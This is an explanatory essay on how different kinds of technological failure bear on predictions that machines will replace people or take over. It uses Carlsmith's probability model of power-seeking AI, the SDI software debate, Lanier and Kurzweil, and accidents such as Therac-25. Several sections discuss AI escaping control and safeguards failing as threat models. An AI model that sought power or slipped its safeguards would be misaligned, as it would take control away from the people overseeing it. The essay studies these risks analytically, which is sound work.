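# Technological Failure in Arguments That Machines Will Replace Humans

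## What it means to assume that technology works or fails

Predictions that machines will replace or overpower people depend on which technologies the predictor expects to work and which to fail. These predictions range from ordinary automation, such as software that handles insurance claims, to the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) permanently escapes human control. People who expect machines to take over often argue that they are improving fast enough to do so. Skeptics often reply that machines always break, and they cite everyday failures such as frozen computers as evidence that there is little to fear. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, for example, has objected that software will fail before machines can take over. Others worry about the failures themselves, because a safeguard may be what breaks.

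These three people could all be right. Each has a different failure in mind, and the word "fail" hides the difference.

### Replacement, takeover and three kinds of failure

*Replacement* means machines doing work or making decisions that people did before, whether or not they do it well. A supermarket that swaps its cashiers for self-service tills has replaced them even if half the customers need help. *Takeover* means machines gaining power over people that people cannot take back. The supermarket can rehire its cashiers, so the swap is not a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a permanent form of disempowerment in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization and any realistic way of restoring it, possibly while people stay alive and prosperous. The paper does not count delegating decisions as this kind of disempowerment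 by itself, because people may still hold the right to decide, have an alternative to the machine, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement.

A *capability shortfall* occurs when a machine cannot do the task it was built for, like a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on the edge of every rug. In a *loss of control*, a capable machine does something its makers or operators did not want, and they cannot stop it in time. An everyday example is a car whose accelerator jams while the engine still works. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that very high capability and a loss of human control would occur together. A *breakdown* occurs when a machine stops working after people have come to depend on it, so it requires that the machine worked earlier. For example, when card terminals go down, shoppers who no longer carry cash cannot buy anything.

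The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al.) also treats reliability challenges and loss of control as separate risks, both under the heading of malfunctions. It describes AI capabilities as "jagged", so saying that "AI works" means little without naming the task. In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

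*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some definitions are more demanding. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) defines alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. According to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), experts think unreliability could become a major problem with agents because people have less control over what an agent does along the way.

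### Three meanings of "assume"

A person who says "assume the machines work" may be supposing it for the sake of argument. She may be treating it as certain, as a firm does when it dismisses its translators before anyone has tested the translation software. Or she may be giving it a probability that she is prepared to state.

A writer can legitimately assume that a technology works or fails without believing it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four barriers that might save humanity from AI: scientific limits, a worldwide ban on the research, AI systems whose goals keep them from doing harm, and human oversight that catches the dangerous ones. When they estimate the chance that one barrier holds, they suppose that the earlier ones have failed. For example, they consider whether a ban would hold if scientific limits failed, without predicting that those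 limits will fail. A reply to them, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then reasoning about how humanity might escape. It would be a serious misreading to treat that assumption as a finding.

Whatever follows from a stipulation stays conditional on it. Suppose that A is "machines become capable of any office job" and B is "most office workers lose their jobs". An argument may show convincingly that B follows if A holds. The probability of B itself is still

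P(B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) + P(not A) × P(B, given not A).

If A is 10% likely, and B is 95% likely if A is true, the argument supports a probability of 9.5% for B. Any additional probability has to come from cases where A is false, which the argument does not cover.

People easily lose track of the "if" in claims about future technology. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, called this mistake "foreshortening the conditional". A sentence begins with a development that is merely possible and ends with a consequence that seems to demand attention now. In his example, it is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the means amounted to murder. The foreshortened version is that anyone who doubts ageing research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann contrasts this with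 the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. That claim led people to ask whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. He thinks those are the right questions, because whether the "if" comes true depends on present conditions.

A decent reply to Nordmann is that an unlikely development may deserve early thought if it would be disruptive enough. I think this reply succeeds only if the person making it has given the development at least a rough probability rather than just stipulating it, since "unlikely but worth preparing for" is already a judgement about odds and stakes. Sceptics can also slip into treating an assumption as a fact. It is reasonable to say that machines will not take over if software stays as brittle as it is, but "machines will not take over, because software is brittle" takes for granted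 that it will stay brittle.

### Karpf's two failure modes

In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* (2023), David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, distinguished two thought experiments about technologies such as AI. In the first, a technology works as advertised, at much larger scale, with results nobody planned. In the second, it breaks down or works less well than its makers advertised, and people build it into important systems anyway.

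Karpf's example of a technology that works as advertised is the AirTag, Apple's small tracking device. A customer attaches one to her keys and finds them with her phone. Once the tags were cheap and common, men began slipping them into women's bags to follow them, and the tags worked the same way for this purpose. Apple later added alerts that warn people when an unknown tag is travelling with them, but only if they own Apple products. Karpf calls this solution far from perfect.

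Karpf's example of technology that does not work as advertised is Theranos, the blood-testing company. *Irrational Exuberance and the "FATE" of Technology* (Lerner, 2018) recounts that Theranos launched in 2003 on the claim that it could identify a range of diseases from an unprecedentedly small drop of blood. It announced its dissolution in September 2018, after years of scandal over allegations that the technology could not do this. By then it had sold tests to the public. Karpf interprets the conduct of Elizabeth Holmes and Sunny Balwani, who ran the company, as a bet that enough time and money would make its promises true, a bet that has worked for plenty of other companies.

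Karpf concedes that the comparison with AI is easy to dismiss, because image generators and chatbots plainly do something. He prefers a parallel with the "big data" enthusiasm of the 2010s. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) examined automated systems that American state agencies used to deliver public services. In Karpf's summary, both the data and the inferences from them were bad, and the public could see neither.

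Karpf thinks people overlook this kind of failure mostly because they assume today's technical problems are temporary. Companies do refine their products, and after decades of faster computer chips, the public expects limits to be overcome. Trade secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking, and people come to treat a product's wide use as proof that it works. In the terms above, people first stipulate that the bugs will get fixed, then come to treat this as certain.

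The evidence since then is mixed. Karpf was sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) was not close. Part of his evidence was that Google's chatbot Bard, when asked to summarize his book, had described a nonexistent book by a different author. Some limits have proved temporary. By February 2026, leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to Bengio and colleagues. But Karpf's main worry still applies, because an institution can adopt a system years before its flaws are fixed. A reader's comment under his essay adds that some firms will use AI to cut staff even if it does not work.

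The choice of thought experiment also affects which remedies people consider. One of Karpf's students thought that the data-analysis company Palantir was evil and that its products were poor. Karpf pressed him to decide which was his complaint. If the products work, the argument is about whether anyone should do the things they help with, such as drone strikes. If they do not work, the minimum test is whether the new system makes fewer errors than the one it replaces, and outsiders need data and independent audits to find out.

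Karpf's pair only partly matches the three kinds of failure. He groups breakdown and capability shortfall together as technology that disappoints. The question of replacement requires separating them, because a shortfall found in testing may keep a machine from replacing anyone, while a breakdown does its damage after the replacement has happened. The AirTag case is mainly one of misuse. Apple did not want the result, but the people using the tags did, and Apple could still change the product.

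### The takeover argument as a product

The argument that machines will take over has several steps, and putting a probability on each makes it easier to see where a given failure belongs. In its simplest form:

P(takeover) = P(capable) × P(control lost, given capable) × P(irretrievable, given both)

"Capable" means people build machines able to take power. "Control lost" means such machines do something people did not want and cannot stop in time. "Irretrievable" means nobody gets a chance to repair the damage or try again. With numbers invented only to show the arithmetic, the chance of takeover might be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%.

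Assuming that technology fails more often lowers P(capable) if the failures are capability shortfalls, but raises P(control lost, given capable) if the failures are in the safeguards (the monitoring, the off switch, and the training meant to align the system).

| Invented case | Capable | Control lost, given capable | Irretrievable, given both | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
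| More capability shortfalls | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| More failed safeguards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Both at once | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

In the last row, all the technology is worse and the risk is unchanged. The effect of assuming that "technology fails" therefore depends on which technology fails. The same is true of the barriers that Cappelen and colleagues describe. Humanity survives if the science of powerful AI proves too hard, which is a failure of technology. It also survives if oversight reliably detects and disables dangerous systems, which requires technology to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can succeed indefinitely, because increasingly powerful systems would need increasingly reliable safety mechanisms, and bottlenecks limit how reliable those can get.

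In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave his own estimates for a longer version, each conditional on the steps before it. He gave 65% to its becoming possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. He gave 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. He then gave 65% to some of these systems seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Finally, he gave 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe, which makes the product of all six estimates about 5%. Grouped into the three factors above, the first five are roughly 0.52 × 0.26 × 0.40.

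Carlsmith did not want anyone to rely on his estimate of about 5%. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also worried that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability regardless of the facts, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

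He also cautions that the steps may be more closely connected than they look. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. This is hard to ensure because one cause can affect several factors. Commercial competition, for instance, may speed up the development of capable machines and weaken the safeguards on them, and the institutions that would prevent a loss of control may be the same ones that would have to repair it.

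A second set of invented numbers shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or rushed, and capable machines arrive with probability 0.8 in either case. In the careful world, control fails 10% of the time, and 20% of those failures are irretrievable. In the rushed world, the figures are 50% and 80%. A forecaster who averages across the two worlds gets 0.3 for losing control and 0.5 for irretrievability, and multiplies these by 0.8 to get 0.12, as before. But control fails five times as often in the rushed world, so if it fails, there is a five in six chance that the world is rushed, and the chance that the failure is irretrievable is 0.7. The correct product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.17.

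The product also covers only one route. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive takeover by an uncontrollable system with an accumulation of smaller harms that weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term to the product for outcomes without a specified catastrophe, because people could lose their influence through gradual institutional change alone. Carlsmith likewise treats the product of his premises as a lower bound, even for the power-seeking scenarios he considered. Showing that P(capable) is small for a decisive takeover does not show that the slower kind is unlikely, since it may need much less capable machines.

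## The argument that software will fail before machines can take over

One reason to assign a low P(capable) is that software is unreliable. The most careful version of this argument came out of a 1985 dispute about whether computers could defend the United States against nuclear missiles.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. Sensors and weapons, many in orbit, were meant to find Soviet missiles in flight, tell the warheads from the decoys and shoot them down, and software would run the battle. David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' work on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned on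 28 June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he had sent with his resignation letter.

Parnas began by explaining why software fails more often than the products of older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a steel beam slightly more, so an engineer who has checked a few loads can trust the beam under the loads in between. But a program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can send it into a completely different one. Computer chips also have many states, but they are built from many copies of small circuits that manufacturers can test exhaustively. Software has little of that repetition. He did not expect better technology to remove this difference.

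SDI's programmers would also have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change some of these on the day of battle. The programmers could not know which of their own sensors, weapons and communication links would still be working by then, and they could not test the system under realistic conditions before a war. Even minor changes to the software of a military aircraft went through ground tests and then flight tests, and bugs still turned up in combat. Finally, a war fought by SDI might be over in about an hour, which would leave no time for repairs. Parnas wrote that military software becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

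Engineers can sometimes design software that keeps going when parts of it fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where experience shows which failures are likely, component failures are rare and independent, the system has spare capacity, and a missed deadline does no lasting harm. Missile defence met none of these conditions.

Parnas also considered other people's proposed solutions. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI had no specification that anyone could trust. Automatic programming, in which a computer turns a specification into a program, needed a trustworthy specification too. Developers built much of the AI of the time by copying experts' rules of thumb and adding a new rule whenever the old ones did not cover a case. Parnas trusted the resulting programs even less than badly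 structured ordinary code, because "one never knows when the program will fail". He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

*Computing for SDI*, a file from the summer of 1985 in the archive of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, contains the retort that no law of computer science makes even the most complex program impossible to verify. That is fair, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody knew how to write a correct specification for a battle with unknown weapons.

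### A shield made of independent parts

The panel continued without Parnas and was more hopeful than he was. In the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the remaining members judged that technology available within several years could produce the software if designers planned the whole system to make the software easy to produce. They shared much of his pessimism about software in general, which they thought was running into "inflexible limits in the complexity and reliability that can be achieved". The contractors whose plans they reviewed had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra, at less than 5% of the cost. The panel thought most of these designs were unworkable.

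The panel preferred to divide the satellites into battle groups that would act largely on their own. Two weapons would then sometimes shoot at the same missile. The panel ran preliminary simulations of the boost phase, the few minutes in which a missile's engines burn. Weapon platforms that chose their own targets during this phase needed only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system would. Dividing the satellites makes the software simpler, confines an error to one group, and lets engineers test one group at a time. If each group works and the groups are independent, the whole system should work. Planners already reasoned this way about America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had ever fired all at once. If a missile hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, they expected about 80% of such missiles to hit.

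This deals well with the problem of size, but much less well with unknown requirements. The 80% is a safe guide only if missiles fail for separate reasons. Suppose every battle group's software contains the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys. Each group will pass its test against American imitations of those decoys, and all of them will fail together against the real ones. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components at once, including those meant as backups. The Eastport Study Group wanted different companies to build different groups, so that they would be unlikely to repeat each other's mistakes. That would help with ordinary bugs, but every company would still have been guessing about the same enemy. The panel also conceded that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that some coordination had to stay, such as deciding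 which warheads to attack first in mid-flight. Engineers would have to rely on simulation to test that coordination.

The two sides never fully answered each other's arguments. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) complained on the panel's behalf that Parnas and another critic, Lin, were responding to their own concerns and not to the report. Congress had meanwhile asked its technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, for a study, and both Parnas and Seitz sat on its advisory panel. The resulting report, *SDI* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988), came closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, and it counted a loss of 90% or more of the system's performance as catastrophic. It also noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become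 highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. SDI officials answered that the software problems were manageable and that earlier weapons, including the Minuteman missile, had entered service without complete tests. The full shield was never built, so neither side's prediction was tested in war.

### What kind of system the argument covers

Parnas accepted that complex software can work, and he asked how the world could have so much usable software if programmers' methods were so poor. He answered that programming is a trial-and-error craft. Programmers do not expect to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as they spent writing it. Managers release it once new errors turn up slowly enough, and users learn to avoid the bugs that remain. His argument therefore applies to systems that must work at their first real use, in conditions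 nobody can rehearse, with no time for repair. It does not apply to a payroll program, where a mistake in overtime pay can be corrected the next month.

Whether the argument applies depends on how machines would take over. Machines that had to overpower people in a single attempt, against opponents trying to stop them, would be in much the same position as the missile shield. But if offices, factories and armies came to rely on machines a little more each year, their makers would have all the time they needed to debug them.

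His conclusion was also about confidence. He thought that nobody could ever know that the shield would work, which is different from knowing that it would fail. That uncertainty is damning for a defence, because people have to rely on it. But a hostile machine can be dangerous without being reliable, just as a gun that fires half the time is still dangerous to stand in front of.

### Lanier's real computers

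In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) used the unreliability of software to argue against the idea that machines would take over. He objected to a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The most dramatic was that computers would overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020, because hardware was improving so quickly. He thought its believers had confused real computers with the ideal computers of thought experiments, which do whatever their programs specify. Real computers break for reasons that people cannot always analyse, and they are hard to improve.

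Lanier's main explanation was that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". A table with a loose screw wobbles, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all.

Lanier then argued that faster hardware would help less than people expected, because the problems grow along with the machines. Under Moore's law, as he described it, the computing speed that a given sum buys doubles about every year and a half. But many programs need more than twice the work for twice the data. A program that compares every item in a collection with every other makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Doubling the data roughly quadruples the work, so the job takes about twice as long even on a computer that is twice as fast. Lanier had noticed something similar on his own laptops. Around 1990 a program took about an hour to index his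 files, and ten years later, on a vastly faster machine, he had to leave it running overnight. He partly blamed hard disks, whose capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them.

Old code makes this worse, because larger programs contain more code from earlier projects with different assumptions, and making the pieces fit takes more effort. Programmers in a hurry leave extra work for whoever comes next. Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that one fast-changing part of a system might learn to rewrite the rest. He replied that in every known example, things that change fast cannot change very much. He gave the example of germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

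From this he imagined two futures. In the first, which is a joke, a Windows crash saves humanity just as superintelligent robots are about to consume it, and the robots are left begging people to reboot them. In the second, hardware keeps improving for another 20 or 30 years, software stays mediocre, and almost everyone spends their time maintaining computers. He called this "a planet of helpdesks" and partly welcomed it because it would mean full employment. He seriously believed that the maddening features of computers were humanity's best protection.

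The crash in Lanier's joke would protect people only if it came before the takeover was complete, stopped all the robots at once, and left none of them able to restart the others. Data centres already restart failed machines automatically. Lanier's serious forecast is also conditional, as he acknowledged. He predicted that computers will not become brilliant engineers if the last fifty years of software are a guide to the next fifty.

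Lanier's own essay also shows why people cannot count on bad software to protect them. Americans, he wrote, borrow money they do not need to impress simplistic credit-rating programs. These programs were not intelligent, and he thought they were not even good, but people had rearranged their finances around them. This is the second of Karpf's failure modes, in which people build a disappointing technology into important systems anyway. If Lanier's argument is right, a takeover by brilliant machines is less likely, but poor machines could still replace people, and he worried about that more than most of his opponents did.

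### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on pattern recognition, was one of the people Lanier had criticised. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for people so deep in today's difficulties that they cannot see where their field is going. His example was the human genome. In 1985, some biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years. But if the output doubles every year, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths, so the job is finished in the fourteenth year.

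Software has no measure of progress like the genome's, where everybody agreed on what finishing meant and could count how much remained. Kurzweil's own figures also support his case less than he supposed. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years. He wrote that teams of three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. That is roughly a twelvefold gain in output per person, or one doubling every seven years, which is close to his estimate. For processors he gave a doubling time of about one year, which over 25 years multiplies the performance that a dollar buys by more than 30 million. These figures support Lanier's complaint that software lagged far behind hardware. They also measure how much software a team produces, which may have little to do with how often the software fails.

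Kurzweil made a stronger argument when he said that intelligent software need not be brittle. He pointed to self-organising methods such as neural networks, which adjust their own internal settings in response to examples. Nobody has to write a rule for every case, so a case without a rule does not make the whole program fail. He thought the brain worked in a similar way. By his count, the useful part of the human genome held about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections because the connections organise themselves as a person grows up.

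Events have favoured Kurzweil on this point. Developers train today's leading AI systems on examples rather than writing their abilities in as rules. Lanier had looked at a decade of work on software that evolves by itself and found nothing that improved software in general, but anyone who extrapolated from that record would have failed to predict these systems. Kurzweil also mentioned, as an attraction, that these methods often behave in ways their designers cannot predict. Parnas had refused to trust the AI of 1985 for much the same reason. Training has made machines more capable without making them easier to predict, and the uneven abilities that Bengio and colleagues describe are a newer kind of brittleness, in which a system rarely freezes and more often gives a fluent wrong answer and continues.

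### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to break down often. He pointed to programs that monitor patients in critical care and to the software that controls a growing share of aircraft landings. He wrote that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, while human pilots had caused crashes.

On 25 February 2009, eight years after he wrote this, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Schiphol airport near Amsterdam. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, gave a height of −8 feet. The aircraft was really at 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, responded to the false reading by reducing thrust, as if the aircraft were in the last phase of its approach.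 The AVweb article's summary blames the autopilot for the loss of power, but the autopilot was steering the aircraft. In the account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, it kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the path down to the runway. With the engines idling and the nose coming up, the aircraft lost speed until it stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. It crashed short of the runway, killing nine people and injuring 120.

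Kurzweil's sentence was true when he wrote it, as far as anyone has shown, and an autothrottle is only one part of an automated landing. But the accident still weakens the reassurance he drew from that sentence. Someone who searched the autothrottle for a bug might have found none, because cutting the power is the correct response to a height reading of −8 feet. The fault lay in a sensor, and in a design that let the autothrottle rely on that sensor alone. A single bad sensor later misled the software of the Boeing 737 MAX too.

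James Albright writes in a commentary on the accident that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could set off this response in flight, and had reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew. The same response had occurred on two earlier flights of the same aircraft. Lacagnina (2010) notes in *Automation at Odds* that three pilots were in the cockpit that morning, one of them as a safety observer. They did not break off the approach, although the instruments showed that they should. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Dutch Safety Board, treats the event as an "automation surprise".

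The autothrottle carried out its task competently at the wrong height, and the crew did not stop it in time. That makes the accident a small loss of control rather than a capability shortfall like that of Lanier's robots, which wait for a reboot. Kurzweil's comparison with human pilots may still hold, since one accident is very little evidence of whether software or human pilots crash more often. But software can contribute to a crash without failing, so "the software did not fail" is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

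### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

Lanier expected bad software to go on annoying people while hardware improved. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described how it could bring the hardware to a halt as well. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined a future without the Singularity, his term for the point at which people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. He called its early years the "Age of Failed Dreams". They come about as follows:

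1. Nobody learns how to write software that makes full use of the growing power of hardware.
2. Ambitious projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and their sponsors walk away. The worst are attempts at total automation. Human flight controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point.
3. Customers lose interest in more advanced hardware, because nobody can exploit it.
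4. Manufacturers slow down their improvements, and Moore's law ends without having met any physical barrier.
5. Research on materials, which relies on new generations of computers, stagnates. Human-level AI never arrives.

By 2040, in Vinge's telling, elderly computer enthusiasts are wandering around their nursing homes asking where the Singularity is.

He did not expect this to happen. The Singularity still seemed to him the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He also did not share Lanier's feeling that bad software keeps people safe. Some consequences might be comforting, since human understanding would have time to catch up, but the nuclear weapons and environmental threats would remain. He thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might even get worse.

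The scenario is useful because each step can be checked separately, and software projects like those it describes have failed. In 2002 the British government launched the National Programme for IT, which was supposed to give every National Health Service patient in England an electronic care record. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the programme would not achieve this and that the £2.7 billion already spent on care records systems had not been good value. That September the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. This is very close to what Vinge described, in which a huge software project fails, money cannot hide the failure, and the sponsor abandons the project.

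But the rest of his sequence did not follow. Some of the programme's products survived, including a national network and a system for storing X-ray images digitally. English hospitals kept buying electronic records, but chose them individually, having learned that a single national plan was a bad way to buy software. It is also hard to say how much of the failure was due to software. Hospitals differed in how they worked and in the systems they already had, and large central contracts required early decisions about what all of them needed. Parnas had observed that people often cannot make such decisions until they have tried using a system.

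Vinge's scenario fails where it infers falling demand for hardware from failed projects. Demand depends at least as much on the ambitious projects that succeed, and one success can be enough to sustain it. Training neural networks turned out to be a way to use almost unlimited computing power without first writing clever software by hand. Companies have responded by ordering advanced chips in far greater numbers, and the largest now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment. This removes the cause of the predicted stagnation. Demand could still fall if these investments disappoint, but it would fall from a very high level, and capable AI would already exist.

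### Code that machines write

Lanier mocked the hope that computers would become smart by themselves and then write their own software. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May. The company was describing its own product, and people still chose the goals and supervised much of the work. Even allowing for both facts, a skeptic can no longer say that machines are unable to write serious software.

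Developers also used AI in 2026 to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. This bears directly on Lanier's complaint about legacy code. Teams put off moving large programs to new languages for years because the work is tedious and risky, so old code piles up. If machines can do this work cheaply, old code need not keep accumulating. But a port is about the most favourable test possible. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, its tests can reveal where the two behave differently, and the developers can correct mistakes after release. Parnas said in 1985 that only people who have built a similar system before can easily settle the requirements in advance. The missile shield was hard because its developers would have had no earlier system to copy, no comparable tests, and no chance to correct mistakes after it was put into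 use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026.

The trial-and-error craft that Parnas described may explain part of this gap. Suppose that writing takes half the work on a program, and testing and correcting take the other half. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time per program falls from 1 to about 0.68 (0.5/2.8 + 0.5), and a team can finish about 47% more programs. Even if writing took no time, output would only double. This calculation is only an illustration, because the study measured activity rather than speed, but it shows how a very large gain in code can become a modest gain in products. AI that tested and corrected programs as well as it wrote them would remove this limit on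 output, except where nobody can say what a correct program would do. The downloads suggest that demand may be a further limit, because people may not want much more software than they already have.

The broad objection that software is too brittle for machines to become very capable has not held up. It depended on people having to write the intelligence by hand, rule by rule. The planet of helpdesks has not arrived either, although, judging by the low figure for releases, people still seem to put a good deal of effort into everything that surrounds the code. Someone who gives P(capable) a low value today needs a different reason, such as a particular ability that training does not seem to produce.

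Parnas's narrower objection holds up much better. Faster programming does not help anyone predict what an enemy will do or rehearse an event that can happen only once. As the Office of Technology Assessment noted, the telephone network became dependable through years of failed calls, after which engineers could fix the cause. AI can speed up the repairs, but somebody still has to be there after the failure to make them. The objection applies equally to any machine that would need to seize power in one unrehearsed attempt and to a safeguard that nobody can properly test until such a machine exists.

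## How complex systems fail, in four cases

Before anyone can repair a failing system, someone has to notice the failure and believe it. Trained people were watching a radiotherapy machine, a nuclear reactor, a missile-warning network and an airliner when each one failed. Only the officer watching the missile-warning network acted in time.

### The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer patients with radiation. The machine could aim a beam of electrons at a shallow tumour, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays for a deeper one. A turntable swung the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient at nearly full strength.

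Clinics in the United States and Canada had eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. For *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the story together from lawsuits and regulators' files. A typical treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Most estimates of the overdoses range from 8,000 to 25,000 rads. Three patients died of their injuries or of complications. A fourth died of her cancer, but had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. The other two survived, but one lost a breast and the use of an arm.

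The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks that stopped the beam when something was out of place, whatever the software did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, and parts of it came from the earlier machines.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although her patient needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. The program was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but a misplaced instruction made it stop checking after the first of several magnets. One part of the program moved the turntable to the position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays,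 and the screen showed the corrected prescription.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The display also incorrectly showed that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overloaded the detectors. Harmless stops were common (another clinic had about 40 on some days), so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, she learned that something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door.

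AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. The clinic went back to using the machine, and three weeks later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. While an operator prepared a treatment, the program ran one routine hundreds of times, adding one to a counter each time. If the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero, and the program skipped the check on every 256th run. On 17 January 1987 the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those runs, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient. The patient was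 supposed to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

AECL claimed 2,700 hours of testing, but a manager later clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Someone who entered prescriptions slowly could have used the machine for years without triggering the Tyler fault. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

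AECL also had plenty of warning before Tyler. It blamed a July 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It replaced the switch arrangement and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. In January 1986, the Yakima clinic reported an earlier injury, and AECL replied that its machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The Hamilton clinic's consultant had already recommended an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one until after the later accidents.

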